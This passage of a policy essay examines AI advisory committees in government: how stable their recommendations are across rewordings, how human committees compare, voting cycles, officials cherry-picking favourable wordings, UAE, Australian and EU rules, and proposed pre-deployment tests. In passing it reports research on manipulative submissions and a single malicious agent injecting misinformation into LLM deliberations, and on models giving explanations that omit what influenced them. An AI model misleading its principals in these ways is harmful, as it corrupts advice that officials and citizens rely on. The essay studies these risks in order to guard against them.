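4. An official who sees one run cannot tell whether this has happened.
5. So somebody must show that a committee is stable before officials rely on it.

### How well the premises hold up

The claim that advice should depend only on what bears on the case needs an exception for ties. If two options are equally good, no fact about the case can decide between them, so something irrelevant has to. One ventilator rule in Zohny's debates openly drew lots among patients with equal survival scores. People can accept such a lottery because they know about it in advance and nobody controls the draw. A committee that picks option B because of a comma is also choosing arbitrarily, but the minister believes that B won on its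 merits.

The claim about harmless variants is true by definition, and the practical difficulty is deciding which rewordings qualify.

The claim about reasons is too strong, because a transcript can give the real reason for ruling out an option even if it doesn't explain the choice among the options that remain. Suppose the health-financing committee recommends B on one wording and A on another, and both transcripts cite a spending cap. The cap cannot explain the choice between A and B. But if the committee rejects option C on every wording, saying C would miss the five-year deadline, the deadline may well explain that rejection.

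An official with one transcript cannot see what the committee would have recommended if the wording had been different. But this is a reason to reject the committee only if the official would rely on the recommendation itself and has something better to rely on. An official who reads the transcript only for objections the ministry overlooked does not need the verdict to be stable. And if the alternative is an equally erratic human committee, rejecting the AI committee gains nothing.

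### Human advisers are unstable too

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, collect cases in which professionals judge the same thing differently, such as two judges in one courthouse who give different sentences for the same crime. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, describes a study of judges in which the average sentence was seven years and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

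strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* explains the book's three sources of noise. Some judges are harsher than others across the board, some react unusually to particular cases, and the same person may decide differently on different days. Rerunning an AI committee on a commercial service measures only day-to-day variation. Human committees usually differ in their members as well, so a fair comparison would also have to swap the AI committee's models or personas.

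Putting people in groups does not remove the noise. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, had two independent committees review each of 882 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them, or 23.0%. Each accepted about 22.7% of the papers, so if they had accepted papers at random they would have disagreed on

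2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%

One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The two committees reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers, so even when a human committee is unanimous, another might decide differently.

Discussion can make decisions more variable. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman assembled 509 mock juries from 3,048 citizens to set punitive damages, which are payments meant to punish a defendant. The juries' awards varied more than the awards individual jurors had favoured beforehand. Discussion raised the large awards and lowered the small ones, and in 21% of cases the jury awarded at least as much as any of its members had favoured at the start. The research was funded by Exxon, which, like any large company, could face such awards.

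The dollar scale was part of the problem. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the median judgment of one group of twelve people predicted that of another group well on a scale from 0 to 6, but very poorly in dollars. Some of an AI committee's instability might likewise come from the form of answer the ministry requires.

The juries fit a wider pattern that Sunstein (1999) describes in *The Law of Group Polarization*, in which discussion tends to move a group further in the direction it already leans. Members follow one another, and most of the arguments they hear support the side the group already favors. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* gives an example on a scale from zero to eight. A group with a median of six before discussion will usually end at seven, and a group with a median of three will usually end at two. The gap between two such groups grows from three points to five, much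 as nearly identical runs of an AI committee move apart from round to round.

But human instability depends on how people run the discussion. Sunstein notes that groups run by the political scientist James Fishkin, which receive balanced materials on each issue, do not systematically polarise. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that the separate assessments of experts judging European research grants agreed closely with each other and with the score the experts settled on after discussion. It also cites studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable.

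### People and models on the same cases

The NeurIPS committees and the juries had different members, so their decisions do not show how one panel would react to a reworded case. Experiments that give people and models the same material in different forms come closer to showing this.

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with a block of incriminating evidence and a block of exonerating evidence. It compared two OpenAI models with judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people from an earlier study. The models and the people rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average rating was when the incriminating evidence came last.

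| | One rating, at the end | A rating after each block |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The order swayed all three models, though it should make no difference. The newer model was the least affected. Telling the models to act as legal experts, reason carefully or prepare to justify their answers did not reliably remove the effect. Asking for an interim rating made the effect larger, which is a reason for caution about committees whose members must report scores in every round.

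In other experiments, people's answers were more stable than those of AI models. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports work by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite. A version of Llama 3.1 that developers had trained to be a chatbot showed this bias, but the version without that training did not, so the bias is not inevitable in language models.

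These experiments tested individuals and single models, and Shimao and colleagues did not test human committees on their policy cases. Nobody can yet say whether an AI committee is more or less stable than the commission it would advise or replace.

That commission is still the right starting point for a standard. A ministry would have little reason to reject an AI committee for reversing itself on one case in ten if the ministry's own experts would do so on one in five. But Kahneman and colleagues describe human noise as a flaw, so matching it is a modest achievement. An AI committee is also far easier to test, so a ministry has less excuse for relying on an untested one. It can put the same question to the committee twenty times in different words, whereas the members of a human commission would remember the question and their earlier answer.

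### When majority rule has no stable answer

A group's decision can also depend on procedure even when every member's preferences are fixed. Suppose three members of the health-financing committee rank the designs as follows and vote on two at a time.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A | B | C |
| Economist | B | C | A |
| Rural official | C | A | B |

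Option A beats B with the votes of the doctor and the rural official, B beats C with those of the doctor and the economist, and C beats A with those of the economist and the rural official. The majority's preferences form a cycle, which *Multidimensional Spatial Voting* compares to rock, paper, scissors. If two options are put to a vote and the winner then faces the third, the order of the votes decides which option wins.

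| First vote | Second vote | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) proved that such cycles are normal when options differ in more than one respect, such as public spending and patient charges. A series of majority votes can then usually lead from almost any option to almost any other. Whoever sets the order of votes could even steer the group to an option that is worse for everyone than another available option.

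Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, thinks people have overdrawn this picture of chaos. If the options differ only in how much the state spends, and each member prefers amounts closer to a personal ideal, the middle member's favourite beats every other option. With two dimensions there is usually no unbeatable option, but there is a central region called the yolk. To find it, plot each member's ideal policy as a point and draw every line that leaves no more than half of the points on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches all these lines. If its radius is r, one vote can move the outcome at most 2r further from its centre. With a radius of 0.1, moving from a distance of 1 to a distance of 5 would take at least

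(5 − 1) ÷ (2 × 0.1) = 20 votes

and a path that short would have to jump back and forth across the space. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, similarly conclude that plausible sequences of votes will probably end near the centre.

In the study by Shimao and colleagues, committees voted once among three options, and the members' preferences themselves shifted when the wording changed, so McKelvey's theorem does not explain the reversals. The theorem matters here because a fixed procedure can make an arbitrary result look stable. With the rankings above, software that always put A against B first would recommend C however the case was worded. The committee would pass a test of rewording, although a different order of votes would have produced a different recommendation. A human committee has the same weakness, but its minutes usually record the order of votes, and a member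 can object to that order.

### Close calls

A defender of AI committees can argue that switching between nearly equal options does little harm. The expected loss is the chance of ending on the worse option, multiplied by how much worse it is. If option B is 1 point worse than A on a 100-point scale and the wording leads to B 40% of the time, the average loss is 0.4 points. A committee that switches only 5% of the time, but to an option that is 50 points worse, loses 2.5 points on average. The first committee would score worse on decision fragility even though its average loss is smaller.

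Close calls account for some disagreement among human committees. At NeurIPS, committee members marked which of their recommendations could have gone the other way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted these borderline cases as agreement, the rate of disagreement fell from 23.0% to 16.0%, which left roughly two-thirds of the disagreements.

The weakness of this defence is that two options may differ greatly even when the committee's scores for them are nearly tied. Average preferences of 0.40 and 0.39 show that the members are undecided, but they may have overlooked that one of the designs would break the spending cap. Two designs can also save the same number of lives but in different districts, which matters a great deal to the people who live there.

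Whether to demand stability also depends on how often the committee decides. A country chooses its system of health financing once, so picking one of two equally good designs by chance need not treat anyone unequally. But if a committee advises on individual asylum claims, chance would give similar people different outcomes. Kahneman and colleagues criticise inconsistent sentencing partly because it is unfair in this way, even when neither sentence is clearly wrong.

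The minister needs to know when the options are close. If the report only recommends option B, the minister may spend money and political capital defending it against an alternative that is about as good.

### Wording that carries information

A speaker's choice of words often tells the listener something. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) discusses two treatments, one with a 10% mortality rate and the other with a 90% survival rate. The rates are equivalent, yet most people prefer the second. Dentella and colleagues do not regard this as simply a mistake, since a doctor may choose the positive or negative description in light of the other treatments available. A patient who responds to the description may be responding to the doctor's judgment.

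Policy documents contain similar hints. In "only twelve rural clinics would close", the word "only" implies that the ministry finds twelve acceptable. An AI committee that responds differently when "only" is removed may have understood both versions correctly.

This is a good reason not to count the word "only" as harmless, but it does not excuse every change of recommendation. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", though the labels seem to carry no information. In Shimao and colleagues' experiments, changing the formatting alone was enough to make discussions diverge. If the ministry's view of clinic closures ought to influence the advice, the ministry can state it as a constraint that others can see and dispute.

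Someone still has to sort the variants, and Dentella and colleagues argue that deciding which sensitivities to remove from a model is a value judgment, because it depends on which outcomes count as good. The patients' advocate may hear a threat in a sentence that the economist considers neutral. Shimao and colleagues screened their variants by hand, which is reasonable for an experiment, but a ministry that favours one option should not be the only one screening the variants for its own test.

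It would be better for people on different sides of the dispute to approve the variants before anyone runs them. If they waited for the results, they could dismiss every inconvenient reversal by saying that the new wording had changed the meaning. They will not agree about every sentence, but a set of variants that they all accept is enough for the requirement. The ministry can run the disputed variants separately to find out whether the recommendation depends on a disputed phrase.

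### Advisers that are stable because they do not listen

An adviser that always recommends option B passes every test of stability, so requiring stability might reward a committee for ignoring the case. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) tested whether small models revised their answers in the same direction when the same pressure came in three different phrasings. SmolLM3-3B was perfectly consistent whenever the message suggested an answer, right or wrong, probably because it adopted the suggestion. Qwen3-4B was more selective about when to change its answers but less consistent, at 79% for wrong suggestions and 60% for correct ones. A ministry that chose between these two models by consistency alone would pick SmolLM3-3B, the less selective one.

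Committees can also be stable because their members hardly ever change their minds, like the debating agents in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*. Agents that exchanged ordinary messages instead of debating changed 15% to 17% of their first answers. Ersoz suggests checking whether members' final votes match their first ones, and argues that if they do, the discussion only looks like deliberation. Matching votes are a sensible warning sign, but his conclusion is too harsh as a general rule because members who were right at the start should not change their votes.

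Agents may even agree more as they drop relevant facts from their discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked the facts that mattered to ethical and news questions and found that discussion removed up to 72% of them while the agents' positions converged. The final positions stayed close to what the underlying models already favoured. A health-financing committee of this kind might recommend B however the question is worded because, by the last round, its agents had stopped discussing the details that distinguish one design from another.

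The remedy is to require responsiveness as well, meaning that the recommendation should change when a fact that ought to matter changes, such as the size of the spending cap. The following figures are invented, and the fact in the last column should reverse the advice.

| Adviser | Changes its advice after a harmless rewording | Changes its advice after a decisive new fact |
|---|---|---|
| Always recommends B | 0% | 0% |
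| Picks one of three options at random | 67% | 67% |
| Follows the facts, with some noise | 5% | 90% |

The first adviser would rank highest on stability alone, and the random adviser would score respectably on responsiveness alone. The gap between the two columns is zero for both of them and 85 points for the third adviser. Even a large gap is not enough if the advice changes in the wrong direction, so someone has to decide beforehand how the new fact should change the advice.

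Designers who pursue stability may also remove useful disagreement. In several of the experiments by Shimao and colleagues, the committees with the least variety diverged least. One goal the researchers give for later work is to find protocols that reduce divergence without suppressing useful diversity of reasoning.

Demanding stability is coherent because disagreement among members is different from disagreement among runs. Five members can argue fiercely and still choose option B by three to two in every run, while another committee can be unanimous in every run but choose a different option each time. Only the second committee's recommendation is unreliable. Kahneman makes the same distinction in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, saying that "noise is the variability where you don't want it" and accepting that diversity of opinion is often desirable. A ministry should therefore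 be wary of any fix that makes the verdict more stable by silencing the rural official.

### Reporting the spread, and who chooses the wording

The ministry can report how often each option came up. The earlier committee split eight for B, seven for A and five for C, so the report would show the minister that it had no clear favourite. A split of 12, eight and none would give the minister a shortlist of two. Reporting the spread addresses much of the worry about close calls without requiring designers to force agreement.

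When two NeurIPS committees judged the same paper, the organisers could see any disagreement and choose a rule for handling it. They accepted the paper if either committee recommended it, unless they found a fatal flaw. This rule let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected.

A spread of answers can also mislead. If the committee picks option B on eight of 20 wordings, that does not mean B has a 40% chance of being the best, because the committee may be biased on every wording. The spread also depends on which wordings are included, so someone who fills the list with phrasings that favour B will raise B's share.

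Deliberate selection is more worrying still. Suppose an official wants option A, which this committee recommends on 35% of wordings. If the official tries five wordings at random, the chance of getting A at least once is

1 − 0.65⁵ = 88%

The official can then show the minister that one transcript, which will contain sincere-looking objections and concessions. Instability therefore matters even in close calls, because even if A and B are equally good for the country, they may not be equally good for the official. An unstable committee lets the official choose between them while appearing to take advice. This also weakens the comparison with human committees, because an official can influence a human commission through its membership or agenda but cannot convene it repeatedly in private and publish only the most convenient meeting.

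Outsiders may also try to influence the result. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* studied submissions written to distort the consensus that a model drafts from people's opinions, and found that their effect varied with the balance of opinion and the style of rhetoric. Wan and colleagues found that a single malicious agent could introduce misinformation into a discussion. Harmless variants will not reveal attacks like these, because the false or manipulative text may stay in every version, so a committee can be stable even when an outsider has influenced its result.

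### The requirement that survives

The strict version of the stability requirement, in which a committee must give the same recommendation on every harmless variant of a case, is too demanding. Few human committees would meet it, and it penalises a committee for changing its recommendation when the options really are almost equally good. It also fails to screen out an adviser that ignores the case, which would pass easily.

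A weaker demand for stability withstands the objections. Before officials rely on a committee's single recommendation, someone other than the committee's sponsor should show how often the recommendation changes across variants that the opposing sides approved in advance, and whether it changes when a decisive fact does. If it varies too much, officials should instead receive the range of recommendations or a shortlist. The acceptable variation depends on the stakes, how unequal the options are, and how erratic the available human advice is. The standard should be stricter when the person who chooses the wording has an interest in the outcome. An official who wants only a list of arguments to check can use the transcript without these tests.

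## Who decides and who answers when an AI committee advises

Even a stable and responsive committee only advises. Someone else has to act on the advice and answer for the result, and governments that use AI advisers insist that this is still a person. How much that means depends on what the person does with the advice. In the health-financing case, four activities are easy to confuse:

- The committee advises when it sets out facts, arguments and objections, such as the risk that option A breaks the spending cap.
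- It recommends when it ends on option B.
- Somebody exercises discretion by choosing among the options the law allows. Here parliament has fixed the deadline and the cap and left the design to the minister.
- The minister decides by signing the order that gives option B legal force.

Deciding doesn't always involve discretion. A clerk who must grant a pension to everyone over 67 with enough contributions makes a decision with legal force but has no choice about the outcome. With an AI committee, the danger is instead that the committee in effect makes the choice, even though the minister still signs the decision.

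### How advice becomes the decision

Suppose the minister has 40 items to deal with before Thursday's Cabinet meeting. The file on health financing contains a one-page summary, a recommendation for option B and a draft order that puts B into effect. Officials wrote all three after the committee had reported. The minister can approve B in a minute by signing the order. The minister is still free to choose A, but that would take another week, because officials would have to draft a new order, the decision would miss Thursday's meeting and the minister would have to justify the delay to colleagues.

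A useful measure of the committee's influence on the minister is how often a different recommendation would have led to a different decision. The number of recommendations the minister approves does not show this, because a minister who approves 95 of 100 may have favoured all 95 options anyway.

Take the earlier committee that recommended option A on only 7 of 20 harmless wordings. Suppose an official picks one of these wordings at random, and the minister would choose A unaided but follows the committee nine times in ten. The chance that the minister signs something other than A is

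0.9 × 13 ÷ 20 = 58.5%

The official's choice of sentence then affects the country's health system more than the minister's opinion does, although the law gives the decision to the minister.

### The UAE's Cabinet advisers

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, it would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. It would analyse these bodies' decisions in real time and give technical advice. The announcement does not state whether the system would have a vote.

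In May 2026 the UAE Cabinet adopted a framework for moving at least half of federal services and operations to agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* gives a two-year deadline and a plan to train 80,000 employees, including ministers. Each ministry's team, headed by its minister, sets the targets and the indicators for assessing the change, so the people responsible for introducing the systems also choose how to measure their success.

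The Cabinet AI Advisor followed on 2 September 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, 32 AI advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet. They compare it with practice abroad and national priorities, then present recommendations. The system also follows up on decisions and their implementation around the clock.

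The advisers base their recommendations on an approved list of inputs and sources. This should keep out unreliable material, but it gives influence to whoever approves the list. If the list for a health reform includes the finance ministry's cost estimates but leaves out the patients' groups' survey, none of the 32 advisers will use the survey. Advisers that measure proposals against national priorities are also unlikely to question those priorities.

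At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved "a system to issue Cabinet decisions, within a governed framework". The Cabinet AI Advisor and other agentic AI support this system, which is meant to keep government work continuous and decisions swift. This could mean that AI drafts decisions and sends them to ministers for approval between meetings, or that it also completes some of the steps that lead to approval. The official account does not specify when a minister must act, so outsiders cannot tell which arrangement the Cabinet has adopted.

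The official account also includes no information on how accurate the assessments were, how they compared with assessments by human officials, or whether anyone reran or reworded a case to see if the recommendation changed. The government may have checked all this privately.

The 32 advisers may not be an AI committee in the sense used here, because nothing in the official account indicates that they exchange arguments or vote. In 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), the AI expert Sami Abdelnour explains how such advisers could divide the work. Different advisers would study a policy's effects on the budget, jobs, families and the environment at the same time, so the file would not have to pass from one team to the next. This is Abdelnour's account, not the government's. If he is right, the experiments on discussion do not apply directly, but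 the ones on shared errors do, because 32 assessments from one model could all contain the same mistake.

Emirati specialists in a national experts' programme welcomed the system and said it would support ministers without replacing them. In Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026), one of them, Sultan Al Raisi, adds that AI's growing role in policymaking needs clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability. Another, Mohammed Al Ketbi, expects government AI to move beyond helping leaders decide, to breaking goals into tasks, monitoring progress and identifying when further action may be necessary. Such a system would influence which problems reach ministers, and this can matter as much as its recommendations.

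### Abu Dhabi's Executive Council

The emirate of Abu Dhabi first used AI to run a meeting of its Executive Council in September 2026, with Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed in the chair. AI tools "shaped discussion on key public programmes", according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

Al Bayan's *خالد بن محمد بن زايد يترأس أول اجتماع لـ"تنفيذي أبوظبي"* (2026) describes what the platform does at each stage of a meeting. Before the meeting, it analyses the proposals and summarises every agenda item. During the meeting, it supplies further summaries and questions, helps members check information and can suggest recommendations. Afterwards, it produces the minutes and lists the required actions. Users can trace its output back to the original documents.

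The council approved expanding one nursery programme from 3,000 to 12,000 places by 2029 and starting a new reproductive-health programme. Sheikh Khaled also ordered the expansion of a neighbourhood-facilities strategy with a budget of 42 billion dirhams. Neither newspaper links any of these decisions to a particular summary or suggestion from the platform, so the platform's influence is unknown.

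Tracing a figure to its source is a safeguard because members can check it themselves. But a summary can cite every document correctly and still omit an important objection. If a summary of the health-financing options left out the distance to rural clinics, members might not ask about it, and accurate minutes would record that nobody had raised it. A council that uses one system for the summary, the questions and the minutes therefore needs someone who has read the original papers.

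### What the UAE decree-law restricts

In December 2026 the UAE issued a federal decree-law on AI in government. Al Amir (2026), in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, reports that the decree-law lets federal entities use AI in their functions and decisions without amending each existing law. AI systems may analyse a matter and help prepare recommendations, but they may not exercise discretionary powers. Using them does not transfer any legal power to them, and responsibility stays with the authority in charge.

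Entities must assess and classify a system's risks before and during its use, and they must check that the system suits the task. People must oversee its output in proportion to the risks, the nature of the use and the system's autonomy. A payment reminder would presumably need less scrutiny than a recommendation on health financing.

The ban on AI committees exercising discretion is sound in principle, but a ministry could obey it without changing much. A minister with 40 items to decide complies by signing, even if he or she follows the committee's recommendation nine times in ten. A law can easily require that a person make the choice, but it is much harder to require that the person seriously consider the alternatives.

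The law may not apply to a committee that only gives advice. Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026) reports that the law excludes uses limited to generating content, analysing information or offering suggestions, as long as the system cannot independently set a course of action or carry out procedures with other tools. A committee that debates three health-insurance designs and produces a recommendation seems to fit that description. The Cabinet AI Advisor is harder to classify because it also follows up on implementation.

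It is also unclear whether the law binds the Cabinet. According to TAG 91.1's *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities*, the law covers federal entities, their committees, and others entrusted with government tasks. The Cabinet will write the general rules on how entities use AI, so if the law covers it, the Cabinet will be regulating its own adviser.

The duty to notify has a similar gap. If AI plays a substantial role in preparing a decision that has legal effects for a particular person, the authority must tell that person, subject to confidentiality and security. If the country in the health-financing case had this law, a patient whose claim was refused under option B would learn that AI had helped to prepare the refusal. But nobody would have to tell the patient that AI had helped to choose option B, because that choice affected everyone rather than a particular person.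 The law also preserves existing rights to object and appeal, but these too help people most when a decision names them.

### Rules in Australia and the European Union

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which advises the prime minister, committed in its AI statement of 1 May 2026 that AI "must not be the final decision-maker on government advice and services" (available in APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet*). A person therefore has to settle the advice before it reaches the minister, whereas the UAE law mainly governs who exercises the power afterwards.

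The department also requires staff to examine AI output critically and be able to justify their decisions. Staff may use only authorised tools and may not enter classified, sensitive or personal information. Cabinet papers in Australia are normally classified, so this rule would keep an AI committee from reading most of the documents that the UAE's system is meant to analyse. The department has appointed an accountable official and a chief AI officer.

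The department also promises models that are "interpretable, fair, and free from bias", with clear explanations of decisions made using AI. No current language model meets that description, and the explanations that models write often omit what influenced their answers. The statement leaves out how the department classifies its uses of AI, so the public cannot tell whether staff use it to draft advice or only to summarise meetings.

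The EU's AI Act mainly regulates particular uses of AI. It bans some, treats others as high-risk, requires transparency for a further group, and leaves most of the rest alone. The high-risk list includes assessing whether someone qualifies for public benefits, examining asylum applications, and helping judges research and interpret the facts and the law. Advising a minister on which health system to propose is not on the list.

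The same committee could therefore face different rules depending on the question. If it assessed one person's asylum application, the Act would require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. If it recommended the rule officials would use to judge every asylum application, those duties would not apply, even though the rule would affect far more people. Lighter duties could still apply. For example, a ministry that published AI-generated text to inform the public about the new rule would have to label it, unless a person had reviewed the text and somebody took editorial responsibility for it.

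Governments can go further than the Act. The Spanish government's *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a guide for public bodies, states as a general principle that professional judgment, responsibility and the final administrative decision always rest with people. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, whose members include officials from several countries, admits in *Governing with agentic AI* (2026) that capabilities are developing faster than the governance needed to keep the systems safe and trustworthy.

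All these rules depend on a person who checks what the AI produces. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies can then make a faulty system look legitimate without fixing it. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

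### How officials use algorithmic advice

People can misuse advice by following it too readily, which researchers call automation bias when the adviser is a machine, or by following it only when it suits them. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made a decision after receiving a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The second and third experiments also tested whether people followed advice more when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group.

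| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert | Followed advice more when it matched a stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 605 | No | Not tested |
| Second | 904 | No | Yes |
| Third | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The third column shows that participants deferred to an algorithm no more than to an expert, but they may have deferred too much to both.

The civil servants may have been unusually careful. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because it relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Officials who have not recently seen such a scandal might behave more like the participants in the second experiment.

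Police officers in another Dutch experiment did use advice selectively. In *'Just Like I Thought'* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Some recommendations agreed with the officers' likely professional judgment and others conflicted with it, and only some came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed those that confirmed what they already thought. Explanations made no detectable difference to their trust, which suggests that a transcript may not change a sceptical official's mind.

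Selective use can waste most of the benefit of good advice. Suppose the question is factual, such as whether option A would exceed the spending cap. A minister is right about such questions 70% of the time and a committee 84% of the time, and their errors are independent. The minister keeps the original view whenever the committee agrees, and gives way in only one in five cases when it disagrees. The final answer is then right with probability

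0.7 × 0.84 + 0.7 × 0.16 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.84 × 0.2 = 0.728

The committee could have raised the minister's accuracy by 14 points but raised it by less than 3. It agrees with the minister about 64% of the time, and each agreement can make the minister more confident.

Giving a minister more material may not improve the decision. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians evidence to interpret. The politicians' existing attitudes biased their reading, and the bias grew when the researchers supplied more evidence. A committee's transcript may have a similar effect on a minister, because it contains arguments for every option, including the one the minister already prefers.

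These experiments used hypothetical decisions and simpler forms of evidence than a committee's report, and none tested ministers who received advice from language models. But they cast doubt on whether a minister's signature is an adequate check. An official may defer too much and pass on the committee's errors, or use its advice selectively and make their own errors appear to have its support.

### Whether a panel persuades more than one model

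A recommendation from five members who argued and then agreed may seem weightier than the same recommendation from a single model. No published experiment appears to have tested this on officials. A simple test would give two groups of officials the same recommendation and arguments, but tell one group that they came from a single model and the other that they came from a committee.

Research on human advice suggests that the committee would persuade more. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (2009), Ilan Yaniv, Shoham Choshen-Hillel and Maxim Milyavsky asked people to estimate the calories in foods and then revise their estimates after seeing other people's. Sometimes the other estimates were independent, and sometimes the researchers had selected them in a way that made them agree more than independent ones would. People were more confident after seeing the artificial agreement,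 although their revised estimates were less accurate. They neglected how the agreement had come about.

An AI committee whose members run on the same model produces this kind of agreement, which reassured one participant in the data-centre study by Pačes-Wiles and colleagues. But people in that study checked claims more often when two personas argued, so readers may be more careful when a committee shows its disagreements and less careful when it ends in unanimity.

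### The objection from legitimacy

Some people would object to government by AI committee even if the advice were excellent. They think citizens who must obey a law are owed reasons for it by people they can hold to account. In a widely used 2007 definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, accountability means that one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences.

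A minister who decides to close rural clinics can be held to account for that decision. Parliament can ask for the reasons, reject them and force the minister out. An AI committee can also give reasons, but it has no office to lose, and its reasons may not describe what led to its recommendation. If the committee in effect made the choice, the minister cannot fully explain it to parliament, and parliament cannot punish the committee.

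Defenders of AI committees reply that ministers have long relied on civil servants, economists and consultants whom voters did not choose and often cannot name. They argue that this advice is legitimate because an accountable minister considers it and takes responsibility for the result, and that the same should hold for advice from an AI committee.

The reply rebuts the claim that every adviser needs a democratic mandate. It is weaker as a comparison between AI and human advisers, because human advisers are accountable in other ways. A parliamentary inquiry can question the economist who estimated the cost of option A. A professional body can discipline a doctor who misrepresents the evidence, and a civil servant can refuse to sign a paper. These pressures give advisers reasons to be careful long before anyone questions the minister.

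AI advice is easier to trace than human advice, because a ministry can save every prompt, message and vote, while a human adviser may influence a minister in an unrecorded conversation. But the record helps accountability only if outsiders can obtain it, and Cabinet advice is usually confidential. The record also has to include the runs whose recommendations nobody forwarded to the minister.

Ministers can meet much of the objection by giving reasons they have checked and are prepared to defend as their own. If a minister says that option A would cost more than parliament allows, the opposition can challenge the figures. Saying only that the committee recommended option B gives citizens nothing to assess. It does not matter whether an AI member first suggested the reason, or whether the committee might have recommended something else on another day. Ministers should not approve an option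 that they can't defend without mentioning the committee.

This works only if somebody is also responsible for how the ministry obtained the advice. A developer trained the model, a contractor wrote the personas, an official worded the case and the minister signed. If the cost estimate is wrong, each can blame another. A department-wide accountable official, such as Australia's, may know nothing about a particular health-financing case. For each recommendation, the ministry needs a named official who can explain the choice of wording and personas, say how many times the committee ran, and face consequences for hiding an inconvenient result.

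In the UAE, voters cannot elect or remove ministers, so the argument that elections hold ministers accountable is weaker. The president and prime minister can still dismiss a minister, and people can challenge decisions that affect them personally. But if the Cabinet relied on bad AI advice about a general policy, the public would have few ways to find out.

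## Tests to run before relying on an AI committee

A ministry can test an AI committee for stability and responsiveness, using a fixed number of runs and a pass mark. The steps here use the invented health-financing case but would suit any choice among a few options. No institution appears to have carried out the whole procedure, though researchers have tried most of its parts.

| Step | What people have tried so far |
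|---|---|
| Fix the question, the permitted use and the pass mark | UK guidance asks for something similar for government models; a proposal for AI committees |
| Let opposing sides approve the harmless variants | A proposal; researchers have used their own reviewers |
| Run the variants and repeat some of them | Tried on AI committees |
| Change decisive facts | Tried on single models; KITA AI has a function for it |
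| Compare with independent votes and a single model | Tried for votes; not yet for a single model under matching conditions |
| Replay recent decisions | Tried, mostly on decisions the models may have known about |
| Set thresholds by stakes, retest and publish | A proposal for AI committees |

### Fixing the question and the permitted use

The ministry first writes down everything that could affect the result: the text of the case, the models and their versions, the personas, the number of rounds and the voting rule. It also states what officials may do with the advice, because a list of arguments needs much less testing than a single recommendation.

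UK departments already have rules of this kind for forecasts, cost models and other analysis. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) divides the work among four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis and signs off a written specification, an analyst does the work, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checks were adequate. One person may fill several roles on a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. The team that wrote the committee's personas should therefore not certify the test.

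### Writing and approving the variants

The team then drafts new wordings of the case, rephrasing sentences in some and changing the layout or the order of the facts and options in others. People outside the team decide which wordings are harmless. In the health-financing case, the finance ministry, a patients' group, the private insurers and the rural districts could each send a reviewer, and the test would include only wordings that all four accept.

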